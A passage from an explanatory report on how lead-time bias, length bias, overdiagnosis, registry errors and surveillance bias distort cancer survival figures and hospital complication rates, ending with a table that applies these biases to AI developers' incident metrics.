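The diagnosis rate fell by 45% between 2012 and 2015. Public debate about overdiagnosis is the usual explanation, but Oh and colleagues point out that the decline began before the debate became prominent in 2014. They suggest that the decline started with new medical guidelines, including Korean advice from 2010 against taking needle samples from most thyroid lumps smaller than half a centimetre.

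They also suggest that earlier screening had used up part of the supply of detectable cancers, which would be a lead-time effect. Their evidence is that the number of cancers diagnosed per 100 needle samples fell from 36.5 in 2004 to 25.1 in 2011. But that ratio would also fall if doctors had begun sampling less suspicious lumps. If earlier diagnosis explained the whole boom, the diagnosis rate should have dropped below its old level once screening declined, but it was still 51.4 per 100,000 in 2015, compared with 31.2 in 2005. This is not a clean test because some screening continued. Jung and Jung (2026), in *Shifting Cancer Landscapes in Korea*, report that incidence has since risen again.

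The decline in diagnoses made outcomes among patients look worse. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, followed 434,228 patients. Thyroid cancer deaths per 1,000 patient-years rose from 0.76 among patients diagnosed in 2013 to 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. Kim and colleagues raised the possibility that doctors were now overlooking high-risk patients.

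Jung, Park and Kang replied that doctors were diagnosing fewer harmless cancers, so dangerous ones made up a larger share of the total. National figures support them against the more worrying interpretation, since deaths fell from 394 in 2013 to 372 in 2018. However, the drop in harmless diagnoses can explain only a small part of the rise in patients' death rate. Diagnoses fell by about a third between those years. Even if none of the people who went undiagnosed would have died, the fall would have raised the rate by only about half, from 0.76 to 1.1.

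Much of the remaining increase probably comes from unequal follow-up, a problem Jung, Park and Kang also raise. The data ended in December 2019, so patients diagnosed in 2018 had at most two years of follow-up, and the risk of death is highest in the first year. Their evidence on cancer stage is weaker. The share of cancers that had spread beyond the thyroid rose from 55.5% in 2013 to 57.7% in 2015, but fell to 52.8% by 2018.

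### Why length bias is harder to correct than lead time

The standard lead-time correction needs only one outside number, the mean sojourn time. Correcting for length bias also requires knowing how strongly a longer sojourn time is associated with a lower risk of death. Screening hides this relationship because the full sojourn time of a screen-detected tumour is unknown. *How well can sensitivity and sojourn time be estimated* (2020) explains that even the mean is difficult to estimate, because slow tumours and an insensitive test can produce similar screening results.

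In the 2008 paper that introduced the lead-time correction, Duffy and colleagues handled length bias with a sensitivity analysis, which repeats a calculation under different assumptions. They divided tumours into two categories, one of which was both easier to find by screening and less likely to kill, and asked how much of the apparent benefit of screening this difference could explain.

The hypothetical figures below show why the answer is a range. Half of all tumours are slow, 30% of patients with fast tumours die, and screening changes nobody's outcome:

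| Slow tumours screening finds | Fast tumours screening finds | Deaths, slow tumours | Deaths, screened group | Deaths, symptomatic group | Apparent reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 30% | 15% | 20.0% | 24.5% | 19% |
| 60% | 30% | 6% | 14.0% | 21.3% | 34% |
| 80% | 20% | 15% | 18.0% | 27.0% | 33% |
| 80% | 20% | 6% | 10.8% | 25.2% | 57% |

Depending on the assumptions, screening with no benefit can appear to cut deaths by 19% to 57%. A registry records only the death rates in the two groups, so it can't show which assumptions are right. The analysis is still useful when a survival advantage is too large to explain under any plausible assumptions.

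Simulations have the same limitation. Roso-Llorach and colleagues estimated that ignoring both lead time and length bias overstates five-year survival by 2.5 to 5 percentage points for women with screen-detected breast cancer. They had to assume how strongly sojourn time is linked to survival, and tried values from none to moderate. With no link and no benefit from screening, length bias would be zero.

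### The dispute over overdiagnosis and lead time

Lead time and overdiagnosis both raise the number of diagnoses when screening begins, and researchers disagree about how to separate them. Duffy and Parmar note that published estimates of overdiagnosis in breast screening range from less than 5% to around 50%, and they argue that studies with short follow-up overestimate it.

Their critics see the opposite error, in which studies overcorrect for lead time and underestimate overdiagnosis. Gøtzsche, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009) discuss a Swedish study in which breast cancer diagnoses were 69% above expectation seven years after screening began. Adjusting for a lead time of 2.4 years and for greater use of hormone replacement therapy reduced the excess to 39%. Gøtzsche and colleagues object that only cancers that would have been diagnosed later without screening have a lead time to correct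 for, so adjusting every screen-detected cancer removes some of the overdiagnosis. In a related criticism of Duffy and Parmar, Zahl argues that "statistical" estimates of lead time are exaggerated. Duffy replied that his paper with Parmar estimated only the effect of lead time by itself, not overdiagnosis.

An early excess of diagnoses is weak evidence of overdiagnosis, but Vratanar and Pohar Perme's Slovenian results suggest that the 40-month average lead time in Duffy and Parmar's model may be too long.

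A randomised trial could measure overdiagnosis directly if the control group was never screened and researchers followed both groups for at least two decades. According to Duffy and Parmar, no breast screening trial meets both conditions. Trials can more easily establish whether screening saves lives, by comparing cancer deaths among everyone in each group, as the European prostate screening trial did. Lead time, length bias and overdiagnosis don't directly distort that comparison, but the comparison depends on accurate death certificates. Holland-Frei Cancer Medicine warns of "sticky-diagnosis bias", in which doctors wrongly attribute a screened patient's death to the cancer the patient was screened for.

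## What cross-country survival comparisons can and cannot show

Governments use survival gaps between countries to set health policy. In European figures for all cancers combined, five-year survival was 64.7% in Sweden and 50.1% in Ireland and the UK. In 2011 the UK Department of Health estimated that England would save 10,000 lives a year if its survival rates matched the best in Europe (quoted by Oke and Fanshawe). This estimate treats the whole gap as preventable deaths. Lead time and overdiagnosis can produce part of such a gap without any difference in deaths, so the true number could be much lower.

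### Survival and mortality across 20 cancers

If survival rises because treatment has improved, fewer people should die of the disease, but if doctors are finding more early or harmless cases, diagnoses should increase instead. *Are increasing 5-year survival rates evidence of success against cancer?* (Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin, 2000) checked both predictions against American data for the 20 most common solid tumours from 1950 to 1995. Five-year survival improved for all 20, by between 3 percentage points for pancreatic cancer and 50 for prostate cancer. Mortality fell for 12 and rose for the other 8.

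Welch and colleagues found that the change in a cancer's survival had no correlation with the change in its mortality (0.00) but a correlation of +0.49 with the change in its incidence. They concluded that rising survival mainly reflects changes in diagnosis, although they consider five-year survival a valid measure for comparing treatments in a randomised trial.

Gigerenzer and Wegwarth cite the zero correlation to rebut Giuliani's comparison of two countries, but the correlation describes changes over time in one country. It is also imprecise, because with only 20 cancers, a true correlation of 0.4 in either direction would be compatible with the result.

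Prostate cancer shows how far the two measures can differ. These American figures come from *Statistics at a Glance* by SEER, the National Cancer Institute's registry programme. SEER's age standard gives higher death rates than those quoted in 2007.

| Year | New diagnoses per 100,000 men | Deaths per 100,000 men | Five-year relative survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 67.7% |
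| 1986 | 117.3 | 35.1 | 78.0% |
| 1992 | 224.9 | 39.7 | 96.7% |
| 2012 | 112.4 | 20.0 | 98.5% |
| 2018 | 119.3 | 19.8 | 98.7% |

Between 1986 and 1992, as PSA testing spread, prostate cancer survival rose by 19 percentage points, and mortality rose too. Over the next twenty years mortality halved, but survival rose by only 2 points because it was already close to 100%. Some of the fall in mortality may be a delayed benefit of the earlier diagnoses. Even so, someone tracking only survival would have concluded that nearly all the progress came before 1992, when mortality was rising.

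### The objection that Welch ignored incidence

Lichtenberg (2010), in *Are Increasing 5-Year Survival Rates Evidence of Success Against Cancer?*, reused Welch's title and disputed his conclusion. Mortality depends on how many people get a cancer as well as on how many of them die:

mortality ≈ incidence × (1 − survival)

Mortality can rise while treatment improves if incidence is also rising. Maruvka, Tang and Michor (2014), in *On the Validity of Using Increases in 5-Year Survival Rates*, give the example of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Between 1975 and 2000, its incidence in the United States rose from 11 to 20 per 100,000 and its mortality from 5.6 to 7.9. If the ratio of deaths to diagnoses had stayed the same, mortality would have reached 10.2. Five-year survival rose from 47% to 70% over the same period.

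After controlling for incidence, Lichtenberg found a statistically significant link between survival and mortality across 24 cancers in the United States and 20 in Australia. He estimated that survival gains had reduced mortality by about 15% in each country. Maruvka and colleagues found a correlation of −0.55 between changes in survival and changes in deaths per diagnosis in their main American data.

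Both methods work well only if the extra diagnoses are of dangerous cancers. If screening adds one harmless cancer for every dangerous one, incidence doubles, the share of patients who die halves, and the number of deaths stays the same. Lichtenberg's equation would attribute a halving of mortality to better survival and a doubling to higher incidence, although neither happened. Maruvka and colleagues use the same death-to-case ratio that underlies Giuliani's figures, and overdiagnosis automatically lowers it.

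Maruvka and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They repeated the analysis for 35 cancers whose incidence had not risen in the United States and still found the link between survival and deaths per diagnosis. This is better evidence, although stable incidence can hide overdiagnosis if the dangerous form of a cancer is becoming rarer. Some of the long-term rise in survival is probably real, but these analyses can't show how much for any particular cancer.

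### How doctors interpret survival rates

Many doctors take better survival as proof that screening works. Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues (2012), in *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?*, surveyed 412 American primary care physicians and asked which findings prove that a screening test saves lives:

| Finding | Physicians who called it proof |
| --- | --- |
| Lower mortality among screened people in a randomised trial | 81% |
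| Better five-year survival for cancers found by screening than for those found through symptoms | 76% |
| More cancers found in screened populations | 47% |

Only lower mortality in a trial proves that screening saves lives. The physicians also assessed two imaginary screening tests. One raised five-year survival from 68% to 99%, and 69% of the physicians said they would definitely recommend it. The other reduced cancer deaths from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people, and only 23% said they would definitely recommend it. Wegwarth and colleagues based both descriptions on real data about prostate cancer screening but did not tell the physicians this.

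The physicians may have preferred the first test partly because a gain of 31 percentage points sounds far more impressive than 0.4 fewer deaths per 1,000. The size of the numbers can't explain the answers in the table, though, because those questions contained no numbers. When the physicians learned that the second test also raised diagnoses from 27 to 46 per 1,000, 62% became more likely to recommend it. The extra diagnoses were not evidence that the test saved more lives, and some were probably overdiagnosis.

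### Whether registry errors explain the British deficit

Survival can also look misleadingly low. In a 2010 BMJ editorial, the epidemiologists Valerie Beral and Richard Peto argued that errors in cancer registration made British survival look worse than it was. Breast cancer mortality had fallen faster in England and Wales than in other large European countries between 1989 and 2006, and they thought this was incompatible with poor survival.

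Beral and Peto suspected that British cancer registries were making two errors. The registries receive death certificates that mention cancer, and if a certificate is the first they hear of a patient, staff search hospital records for the date of diagnosis. Beral and Peto thought staff often found the date when the cancer came back instead, so a woman who had lived for eight years after her diagnosis might appear to have survived for only a few months. This is the reverse of lead-time bias, because survival is measured from too late a date. They also suspected that the registries never heard of some women who were treated successfully, which would make the death rate among registered patients too high. A developer that learned of AI incidents mainly when they caused serious harm would have similar gaps in its records.

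Woods, Coleman and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence against the proposition that "UK cancer survival statistics are misleading"*, used registry data from England and Wales to calculate how large these errors would have to be to explain the survival gap between England and Sweden. For women diagnosed with breast cancer in 1995–1999, the gap was 4.7 percentage points at one year and 7.3 at five years.

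The simulation lengthened the survival of between 5% and 70% of the patients who had died, by averages of six months to ten years, to mimic wrong diagnosis dates. Such errors could explain the gap in one-year survival only if they averaged more than a year for more than 70% of the women who had died, and the gap in five-year survival only if they averaged at least five years for 30% of them. But the error could affect only patients whose diagnosis date registry staff had searched for after receiving a death certificate, and in the West Midlands these were just 9.7% of the breast cancer patients who died.

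To simulate missing survivors, they duplicated the records of randomly chosen women who had lived at least five years:

| Share of long-term survivors missing | Increase in one-year survival | Increase in five-year survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 20% | 0.9 points | 3.4 points |
| 40% | 2.1 points | 7.4 points |
| Gap with Sweden | 4.7 points | 7.3 points |

If 40% of survivors were missing from the records, the five-year gap would disappear, but more than half of the one-year gap would remain. It would also mean that true British incidence was over 30% higher than recorded, and at least 10% higher than anywhere else in Europe. Woods and colleagues judged this implausible and concluded that the survival deficit was real. They thought it was probably due to late diagnosis, lower spending on health care and poorer treatment.

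Their case is weaker for bowel cancer. If half the dates traced from death certificates were wrong, the registries would need to have missed only 10% of long-term survivors to explain the five-year gap. Møller, Richards and colleagues (2011) provide the missing check in *Completeness of case ascertainment and survival time error in English cancer registries*, which compares registrations from 2001–2007 with hospital records. They found both errors, but the hospital records added only 1.9% to bowel cancer cases and 2.0% to breast cancer cases. Correcting both errors raised one-year survival by 1.0 percentage points for bowel cancer, 0.8 for lung cancer and 0.4 for breast cancer.

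Møller and colleagues could not find every missing patient, since they counted only those who had surgery and the hospital data excluded some private care. The older data were also less reliable. In the mid-1990s, 15% to 20% of registrations at the Thames Cancer Registry, which covered London, came only from death certificates, compared with 1.6% in 2008. Beral and Peto's criticism would have been more reasonable if they had confined it to the earlier period.

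Later work also suggests that registration errors affect survival estimates too little to explain the largest gaps between countries. Andersson, Rutherford and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the impact of cancer registry completeness on international cancer survival differences*, simulated 216 combinations of cancer type and registry error. In their main scenarios, even failing to register 20% of patients at diagnosis lowered estimated five-year survival by less than 4 percentage points. The largest gaps between the seven countries in their project were about 12 percentage points, for stomach and colon cancer.

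The dispute became unusually hostile. Coleman, Rachet and colleagues (2011), in *Rebuttal to editorial saying cancer survival statistics are misleading*, called the editorial "indefensible" and asked the BMJ to withdraw it. They also pointed out that one of its two authors had helped publish survival estimates from the same registry in 1999 without mentioning these problems.

### What a real survival deficit means

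Woods and colleagues did not simulate lead time or overdiagnosis, so either could still contribute to a survival gap that registry errors do not explain. Late diagnosis, one of their explanations, shortens lead time and so lowers recorded survival even if patients die on the same date. It can also cause deaths by delaying treatment, and a survival gap combines these effects.

Mortality helps to separate real improvement from lead-time bias. Woods and colleagues note that in the 1980s breast cancer killed 42 women per 100,000 each year in the UK and 26 in Sweden. British mortality then fell faster but, because it started so much higher, was still higher in 2006. British five-year survival rose by about ten percentage points from the late 1980s to the late 1990s, so roughly a third fewer patients were dying within five years. Mortality fell by 35% over a similar period. This agreement is good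 evidence that much of the improvement in survival was real.

Researchers can also compare patients with cancer at the same stage, but countries may assign stages differently. Oke and Fanshawe describe a study of 131 lung cancer patients whom doctors staged with both older and newer imaging. The newer scans moved 25 of the 67 early-stage patients into the advanced group. These 25 had done worse than the other early-stage patients but better than those already in the advanced group. Six-month survival therefore rose from 76% to 84% in the early group and from 36% to 42% in the advanced group, although no patient lived any longer. A country with better scanners can have higher survival at every stage for this reason alone.

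### Why mortality also needs checking

Mortality avoids these problems, but it depends on how common the disease is as well as how well it is treated. *Survival is not the same as mortality!*, a letter to the BMJ by Brewster, Coleman and colleagues (2005), pointed out that for many years most patients with lung or stomach cancer had died of it, so trends in deaths mainly followed trends in new cases. If smoking declines, lung cancer mortality will fall even if hospitals do not improve.

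Mortality also lags behind changes in care, by ten years or more for a disease as slow as prostate cancer.

Death rates also depend on how doctors and statisticians record the cause of death. England changed its rules for selecting the underlying cause twice in about twenty years, which significantly affected the figures for prostate and breast cancer. Sticky-diagnosis bias, the tendency to attribute deaths from other causes to a cancer the patient was known to have, could explain part of the rise in American prostate cancer mortality between 1986 and 1992, when many more men had been diagnosed with the disease.

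Relative survival compares patients' deaths from all causes with those expected in the general population, so it does not depend on the recorded cause of death. But registries still need to learn which patients have died. According to Woods and colleagues, missing 5% of deaths would raise estimated five-year survival by 1.7 percentage points for breast cancer and 5.9 for lung cancer.

For these reasons, Brewster and colleagues recommend reading incidence, survival and mortality together. The combinations below suggest different explanations:

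| Incidence | Survival | Mortality | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher | Higher | Unchanged | Doctors are finding more harmless cases |
| Unchanged after an initial surge | Higher | Unchanged | Doctors are finding the same cases earlier, without benefit |
| Unchanged | Higher | Lower | Treatment has improved, or earlier diagnosis is helping |
| Higher | Unchanged | Higher | More people are getting the disease |
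| Higher | Higher | Lower | More detection has accompanied a real improvement |

These explanations are only likely, because opposite changes can cancel out. For example, mortality could stay flat if treatment improved while the disease became more common. The last combination is also ambiguous, since the improvement might come from the extra detection or from better treatment introduced at the same time. Distinguishing the two usually requires a randomised trial.

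### The European prostate screening trial

*European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that began in 1993 and followed 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 in eight countries. Researchers randomly assigned the men to repeated invitations for a PSA test or to no invitation. After a median of 23 years, prostate cancer mortality was 13% lower in the invited group (95% confidence interval 5% to 20%), and incidence was 30% higher.

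Sensible Medicine's *The PSA Screening Test and Humility* reports that 1.4% of the men invited to screening died of prostate cancer, compared with 1.6% of the others. Inviting 456 men prevented one death, with a confidence interval of 306 to 943. Screening also led to 27 additional diagnoses per 1,000 men, or about 12 for each death prevented. The equivalent figure for thyroid cancer in South Korea is about 290, even on the most favourable reading. Searching harder for cancer can therefore save lives as well as inflate survival rates, and the number of extra diagnoses per life saved varies greatly.

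The trial also shows how much statistics based only on diagnosed patients can exaggerate a real benefit. Mortality was 13% lower in the invited group, but deaths per diagnosis were 33% lower, because dividing the 0.87 mortality ratio by the 1.30 incidence ratio gives 0.67. Someone who looked only at diagnosed men would have thought the benefit more than twice as large as it was.

Prostate cancer grows so slowly that the benefit of screening took decades to emerge, and a shorter trial would have made screening look worse. After 16 years, researchers estimated that preventing one death took 628 invitations to screening and 18 additional diagnoses. Gratzer's 2007 belief that PSA testing saves lives was therefore partly right.

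### Prostate cancer in the United States and the UK today

Five-year relative survival for prostate cancer in the United States is 98.2%, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's page *Prostate Cancer*, which uses SEER data. Nuffield Trust's *Cancer survival rates* gives 89.5% for men diagnosed in England between 2018 and 2022. The gap has fallen from 24 percentage points in the official rates of 2007 to under 9, almost entirely because survival rose in England.

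The latest mortality rates are harder to compare because they use different age standards. Prostate Cancer UK's *Evidence review of prostate cancer mortality* (2025) lists 43.0 deaths per 100,000 men in England in 2021, while SEER gives 18.9 for the United States in 2020–2024. The standard used for the British figure gives more weight to old men, so comparing the two rates directly exaggerates how much higher English mortality is.

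| Measure | United States | England or UK | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five-year survival | 98.2% | 89.5% (England) | AACR; Nuffield Trust |
| Deaths per 100,000 men, on different age standards | 18.9 | 43.0 (England) | SEER; Prostate Cancer UK |
| Deaths per year | 36,320 (estimate for 2026) | about 12,300 (UK) | SEER; Cancer Research UK |
| Share of deaths at age 75 or over | 66% | 76% (UK) | SEER; Cancer Research UK |

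The numbers of deaths allow a rough comparison without either age standard. The UK figures come from Cancer Research UK's *Prostate cancer mortality statistics*. The United States, with about 340 million people, has 107 prostate cancer deaths a year per million people, and the UK, with about 69 million, has 178. Much of this difference is among men aged 75 and over, who make up a larger share of the British population. Below that age, the United States has about 37 deaths per million and the UK has 43, which is 17% more.

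British mortality is also high by European standards. Prostate Cancer UK puts the 2018 UK rate at 40 per 100,000 men, against a European average of 33. Less screening could account for some of the British excess over the United States. If PSA testing reduces mortality by 13%, as in the European trial, a country without it would have about 15% more deaths than an otherwise identical country with it. That is close to the 17% gap below age 75, but this may be a coincidence, because Britain and the United States also differ in treatment and in how common dangerous prostate cancer is.

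## Surveillance bias: hospitals that look harder record more harm

A country that looks harder for cancer reports better survival, which makes its health care look better. Looking harder has the opposite effect on a hospital's complication rate, because every extra complication that staff find counts against the hospital. Surveillance bias is a difference in recorded events caused by a difference in how hard each party looks. In a 2011 commentary, the Johns Hopkins researchers Elliott Haut and Peter Pronovost summed it up as "the more you look, the more you find", as HealthExec's *JAMA commentary* reports. If false alarms are rare, then roughly:

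recorded rate = true rate × detection sensitivity

Detection sensitivity is the probability that the hospital's testing finds a true complication.

Lead-time and length-time bias distort what seems to happen to patients after diagnosis, whereas surveillance bias distorts the number of events recorded. Surveillance bias overlaps with overdiagnosis, since some of the extra findings may be harmless. But a comparison between two hospitals can still be fair if both overdiagnose equally, and it is unfair if one tests more than the other, even when every complication is dangerous. AI developers' incident rates also count detected events, so hospital complication rates are a closer precedent for them than cancer survival rates are.

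### Blood clots after surgery

The best-studied example is venous thromboembolism, in which a blood clot forms in a deep vein, usually in the leg, and can travel to the lungs and kill the patient. Many leg clots cause no symptoms, and doctors disagree about whether to scan patients who seem well.

Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, used Medicare claims for 954,926 patients whom 2,786 American hospitals discharged after major surgery in 2009–2010. They divided the hospitals into quarters by how often they ordered scans that can detect clots. The last row below is a rough calculation from the other two:

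| Measure | Lowest quarter for imaging | Highest quarter for imaging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scans per 1,000 patients | 32 | 167 |
| Clots per 1,000 patients, adjusted for risk | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| Clots per 100 scans | 16 | 8 |

The hospitals that scanned most often recorded 2.7 times as many clots as those that scanned least often, but their scans were only about half as likely to find one. This suggests that they were scanning many patients with weaker signs of a clot, not just treating sicker patients.

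Bilimoria and colleagues also scored hospitals on features that suggest quality, such as size and number of accreditations. Hospitals in the highest quarter of scores complied with recommended clot prevention more often than those in the lowest (95.5% versus 93.3%), yet they recorded more clots (6.4 versus 4.8 per 1,000). They interpreted this as a sign of surveillance bias. The evidence is limited because prevention differed by only about two percentage points and large hospitals may treat patients whose higher risk doesn't appear in insurance claims.

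### Why adjusting for patient risk does not solve the problem

Critics of this research objected that insurance claims record both clots and patients' risks poorly. *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates* (Ju, Chung and colleagues, 2014) therefore used clinical data from a surgical quality programme at 208 hospitals and adjusted in detail for patients' risks. The share of patients with a clot within 30 days of surgery still rose from 1.13% in the quarter of hospitals that used imaging least to 1.92% in the quarter that used it most. No other hospital characteristic was significantly associated with the clot rate.

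The gap was 70%, compared with 170% in the claims data. Better data may have removed part of the original gap, although the two studies also covered different hospitals.

Risk adjustment compares the clots a hospital records with the number expected for patients of similar age, health and type of operation. Suppose two hospitals have identical patients and a true rate of 20 clots per 1,000. One finds 25% of its clots and records 5.0 per 1,000, while the other finds 67.5% and records 13.5. Because the patients are identical, both hospitals have the same expected number, so the second still looks 2.7 times worse after adjustment.

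Adjusting for patient data could correct surveillance bias only if those data predicted how hard each hospital looks for harm. Chung, Ju and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of hospital factors*, found that high imaging use depended on teaching status, the number of trainee doctors per bed, the malpractice environment and the local market. They concluded that how much hospitals scan depends mainly on non-clinical factors.

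Adjusting for the number of scans would hide part of a hospital's worse record. Doctors order scans when they suspect clots, so a hospital with more real clots will do more scanning.

### Whether hospitals with more clots really have more

A correlation between scans and clots can't show which causes the other. In a 2017 review, Chen, Chan and Alligood found that eight of ten studies of clots reported surveillance bias, but the two of these on surgical patients relied on circumstantial evidence.

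*Association Between Inpatient Surveillance and Venous Thromboembolism Rates After Hospital Discharge* (2015), by Carla Holcomb and colleagues, tested whether more scanning in hospital leads to fewer clots afterwards. It covered 25,975 patients who had surgery at 79 Veterans Affairs hospitals, of whom 296 had a clot in hospital and 114 had one after discharge but within 30 days of surgery. Hospitals that scanned more recorded more clots before discharge (correlation 0.33), but not fewer afterwards (correlation 0.03).

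If the extra tests had mostly found clots that were about to cause symptoms, fewer clots should have appeared after discharge. But 114 clots is fewer than 1.5 per hospital, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Hospitals with more clots before discharge also had more afterwards, even after adjustment for testing and patient type. Holcomb and colleagues concluded that some hospitals probably have higher-risk patients and may test more for that reason (Healio, *Hospital VTE surveillance fails to decrease rates after discharge*, 2015). This is a reasonable objection to attributing the whole gap between hospitals to surveillance bias, though the result was only borderline significant.

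### What happens when similar patients get different tests

Studies of injured patients better isolate the effect of testing. Shackford, Cipolle and colleagues (2016) compared two American trauma centres whose patients had similar injuries and clot risk. Scripps Mercy scanned patients' legs repeatedly, while Christiana Care scanned only those with symptoms. The odds of a leg-clot diagnosis were 5.3 times higher at Scripps Mercy, but the rate of lung clots was 0.4% at both centres. About three patients at one centre and two at the other had lung clots, too few to show whether the scans prevented lung clots.

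Comparisons over time are harder to interpret. Haut, Noll and Efron studied a trauma centre that introduced a guideline for ultrasound screening in 1998. Scans rose from 20.9 to 81.5 per 1,000 admissions, and detected leg clots rose from 0.7 to 7.0. Clots per scan more than doubled, which extra scanning alone would not normally cause. Doctors may have become better at choosing whom to scan, or true risk may have risen.

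The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial. For *Trauma patients at risk for venous thromboembolism* (2021), Kay and colleagues randomly assigned 1,989 patients at one trauma centre to routine leg ultrasound or to no routine scans. The routine group had scans on days 1, 3 and 7 and then weekly. These are the numbers of patients with each kind of clot found in hospital:

| Location of clot | Routine ultrasound (995 patients) | No routine ultrasound (994 patients) |
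| --- | --- | --- |
| Leg, below the knee | 124 | 8 |
| Leg, above the knee | 19 | 8 |
| Lungs | 1 | 9 |

Random assignment gave the two groups similar underlying risk, so the fifteenfold difference in clots found below the knee must come almost entirely from looking harder in one group. Yet the group with far more recorded clots had fewer lung clots, perhaps because doctors treated leg clots before they could travel. Only ten patients had lung clots, so the size of this benefit is very uncertain, and Kay and colleagues found no difference in clots or overall mortality after 90 days.

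The effect of surveillance also depends on which events a measure counts. Patient Safety Indicator 12 (PSI-12), an American measure of clots after surgery, now includes lung clots and leg clots above the knee, but not those below it. Under the same rule, the trial's totals would be 20 with routine ultrasound and 17 without, counting anyone with both kinds twice. Restricting a measure to more serious events can therefore remove much of the bias, at least when less thorough testing still finds most of those events.

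A hospital's apparent record can change quickly when it scans more patients. *Preoperative prevalence and risk factors for thromboembolic events following tibial plateau fractures* (Herold, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed patients in Dresden awaiting surgery for a break at the top of the shinbone. Until August 2020, doctors scanned only patients with suspected clots and found clots in 9 of 246 cases, or 3.7%. After a patient died from a clot, the hospital introduced routine ultrasound, which raised the figure to 41 of 205, or 20.0%.

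Of those 41 clots, 28 had caused no symptoms. Clots with symptoms rose from 3.7% to 6.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Herold and colleagues therefore attribute the overall increase to more thorough diagnosis, not to a real rise in clots.

Three of the nine cases (33%) involved lung clots before routine scanning, compared with one of the 41 (2%) afterwards. The hospital's total looks much worse under routine scanning, even though the share of cases that reached the lungs fell. Neither change is good evidence about the quality of care.

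More frequent testing may raise the count further. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* reports clots in 5.5% of patients when doctors scanned on suspicion, 15.1% with a routine scan on day seven, and 20.7% with scans twice a week. Each of the two higher figures comes from a single group of patients, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

### The incentive to test less

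A hospital can improve its recorded clot rate by doing fewer scans. If unequal testing explained the whole gap in the 2013 study, a hospital that moved from the highest quarter for imaging to the lowest would record 63% fewer clots without preventing any. Medicare also refuses to pay for the extra care that some of these clots require. Haut and Pronovost called this "a clear incentive to avoid diagnosing this event" and warned that doctors might avoid appropriate tests (Clark, 2011, *Pronovost*).

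Since the 2015 fiscal year, Medicare has reduced payments to hospitals that perform worst on a group of complication measures. *Hospital Characteristics Associated With Penalties* (Rajaram, Chung and colleagues, 2015) examined which hospitals were penalised. Infection Control Today reports that Medicare penalised 37 of the 55 hospitals with the highest quality score, but only 53 of the 422 with the lowest. The high-scoring hospitals did better on nine of ten other published measures.

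Rajaram and colleagues suggested surveillance bias and differences in information technology as possible explanations. They found that the penalties fell heavily on hospitals that seem good by other standards, but their data do not show that hospitals reduced testing in response.

The timing of a test matters too, because PSI-12 excludes clots that staff record as present when the patient arrived. *The role of early venous duplex screening in improving patient safety indicator-12* (Surti, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined 104 planned-surgery patients at one Los Angeles hospital whom the measure had counted as having a clot. All had an ultrasound within 48 hours of admission. About 11% of the 56 scans done before surgery found a clot. Of all 104 patients, 9% had no confirmed clot during their stay.

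Scanning early could therefore improve a hospital's score, as long as staff record what they find, while scanning later could worsen it. Under this rule, a hospital aiming only to improve its score would scan patients on arrival and not afterwards.

### Haut and Pronovost's remedies

Haut and Pronovost mainly proposed standardising how hospitals search for clots. Guidelines would specify which patients to test, with which test and how often, and would give the test's error rates. If every hospital then detected the same share of its clots, that share would cancel out in the ratio of two hospitals' rates, even if all of them missed some clots.

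Writing a protocol does not ensure that staff follow it. In Dresden, consistent screening took about two years to establish, and doctors scanned only 205 of the 308 fractures treated after the policy changed. American hospitals share official definitions for bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in large veins), but Lin, Hota and colleagues (2010) point out in *Quality of Traditional Surveillance for Public Reporting of Nosocomial Bloodstream Infection Rates* that comparisons are valid only if staff also look for these infections consistently. In one study in Chen and colleagues' review, intensive care units that searched more aggressively reported higher infection rates.

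Standard testing also costs money and can lead to unnecessary treatment. Haut and Pronovost therefore wanted policymakers to weigh each measure's value against the cost of collecting it, and to review its benefits and harms after introducing it.

Where standard testing is too expensive or risky, they proposed examining the care patients received. The simplest measure is the share of eligible patients who get recommended clot prevention, which does not depend on how many clots doctors find. But compliance with the official prevention measures was close to 100% by 2009, according to Healio, so it could hardly distinguish good hospitals from bad ones. Holcomb and colleagues also found no association between compliance and clot rates.

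Haut and Pronovost suggested instead measuring the share of patients with clots who had received a proper risk assessment and preventive treatment. One could similarly check which safeguards an AI developer had in place when an incident occurred. Haut and his colleagues later applied the idea to clots that a Maryland state programme had counted against hospitals. He told Medical Xpress (2015) that in nearly half of the cases they reviewed, the patient had received best-practice prevention. Shackford and colleagues found that 99% of the 80 patients with clots in their two trauma centres had received some form of prevention beforehand.

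This check separates failures of care from bad luck, but it reduces surveillance bias only if hospitals report the result as a share of the patients found to have clots. Suppose half the patients with clots at each of two hospitals missed some recommended care. If one hospital finds 100 clots and the other finds 40, they will report 50 and 20 preventable clots, and the hospital that looked harder will again appear 2.5 times worse.

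## Which AI safety metrics inherit which bias

An AI developer that monitors its systems closely will report more incidents than one that doesn't, just as hospitals that scan more patients report more blood clots. Some of its other figures will look better for the same reason. It finds more minor failures, so a smaller share of its incidents is serious. It also finds faults earlier, so more time passes between detection and any harm.

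The table below assumes that a developer starts monitoring more closely while its systems, their use and its repair dates stay the same. **Exposure** is the amount of use in which an incident could occur, such as sessions, users or miles driven. The **serious share** is serious incidents divided by all detected incidents, which corresponds to deaths divided by diagnoses.

| Metric | Bias | Effect of closer monitoring on the figure | The developer looks |
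| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents per million sessions | Surveillance bias | Rises | Worse |
| Serious share | Surveillance bias, overdiagnosis | Falls, if the extra incidents are mostly minor | Better |
| Time from detection to harm | Lead-time bias | Lengthens | Better |
| Time from detection to repair | Lead-time bias, and a changed mix of faults | Lengthens or shortens | Worse or better |
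| Serious harms per million sessions | Surveillance bias, if some serious harms go unnoticed | Unchanged, or rises | The same or worse |

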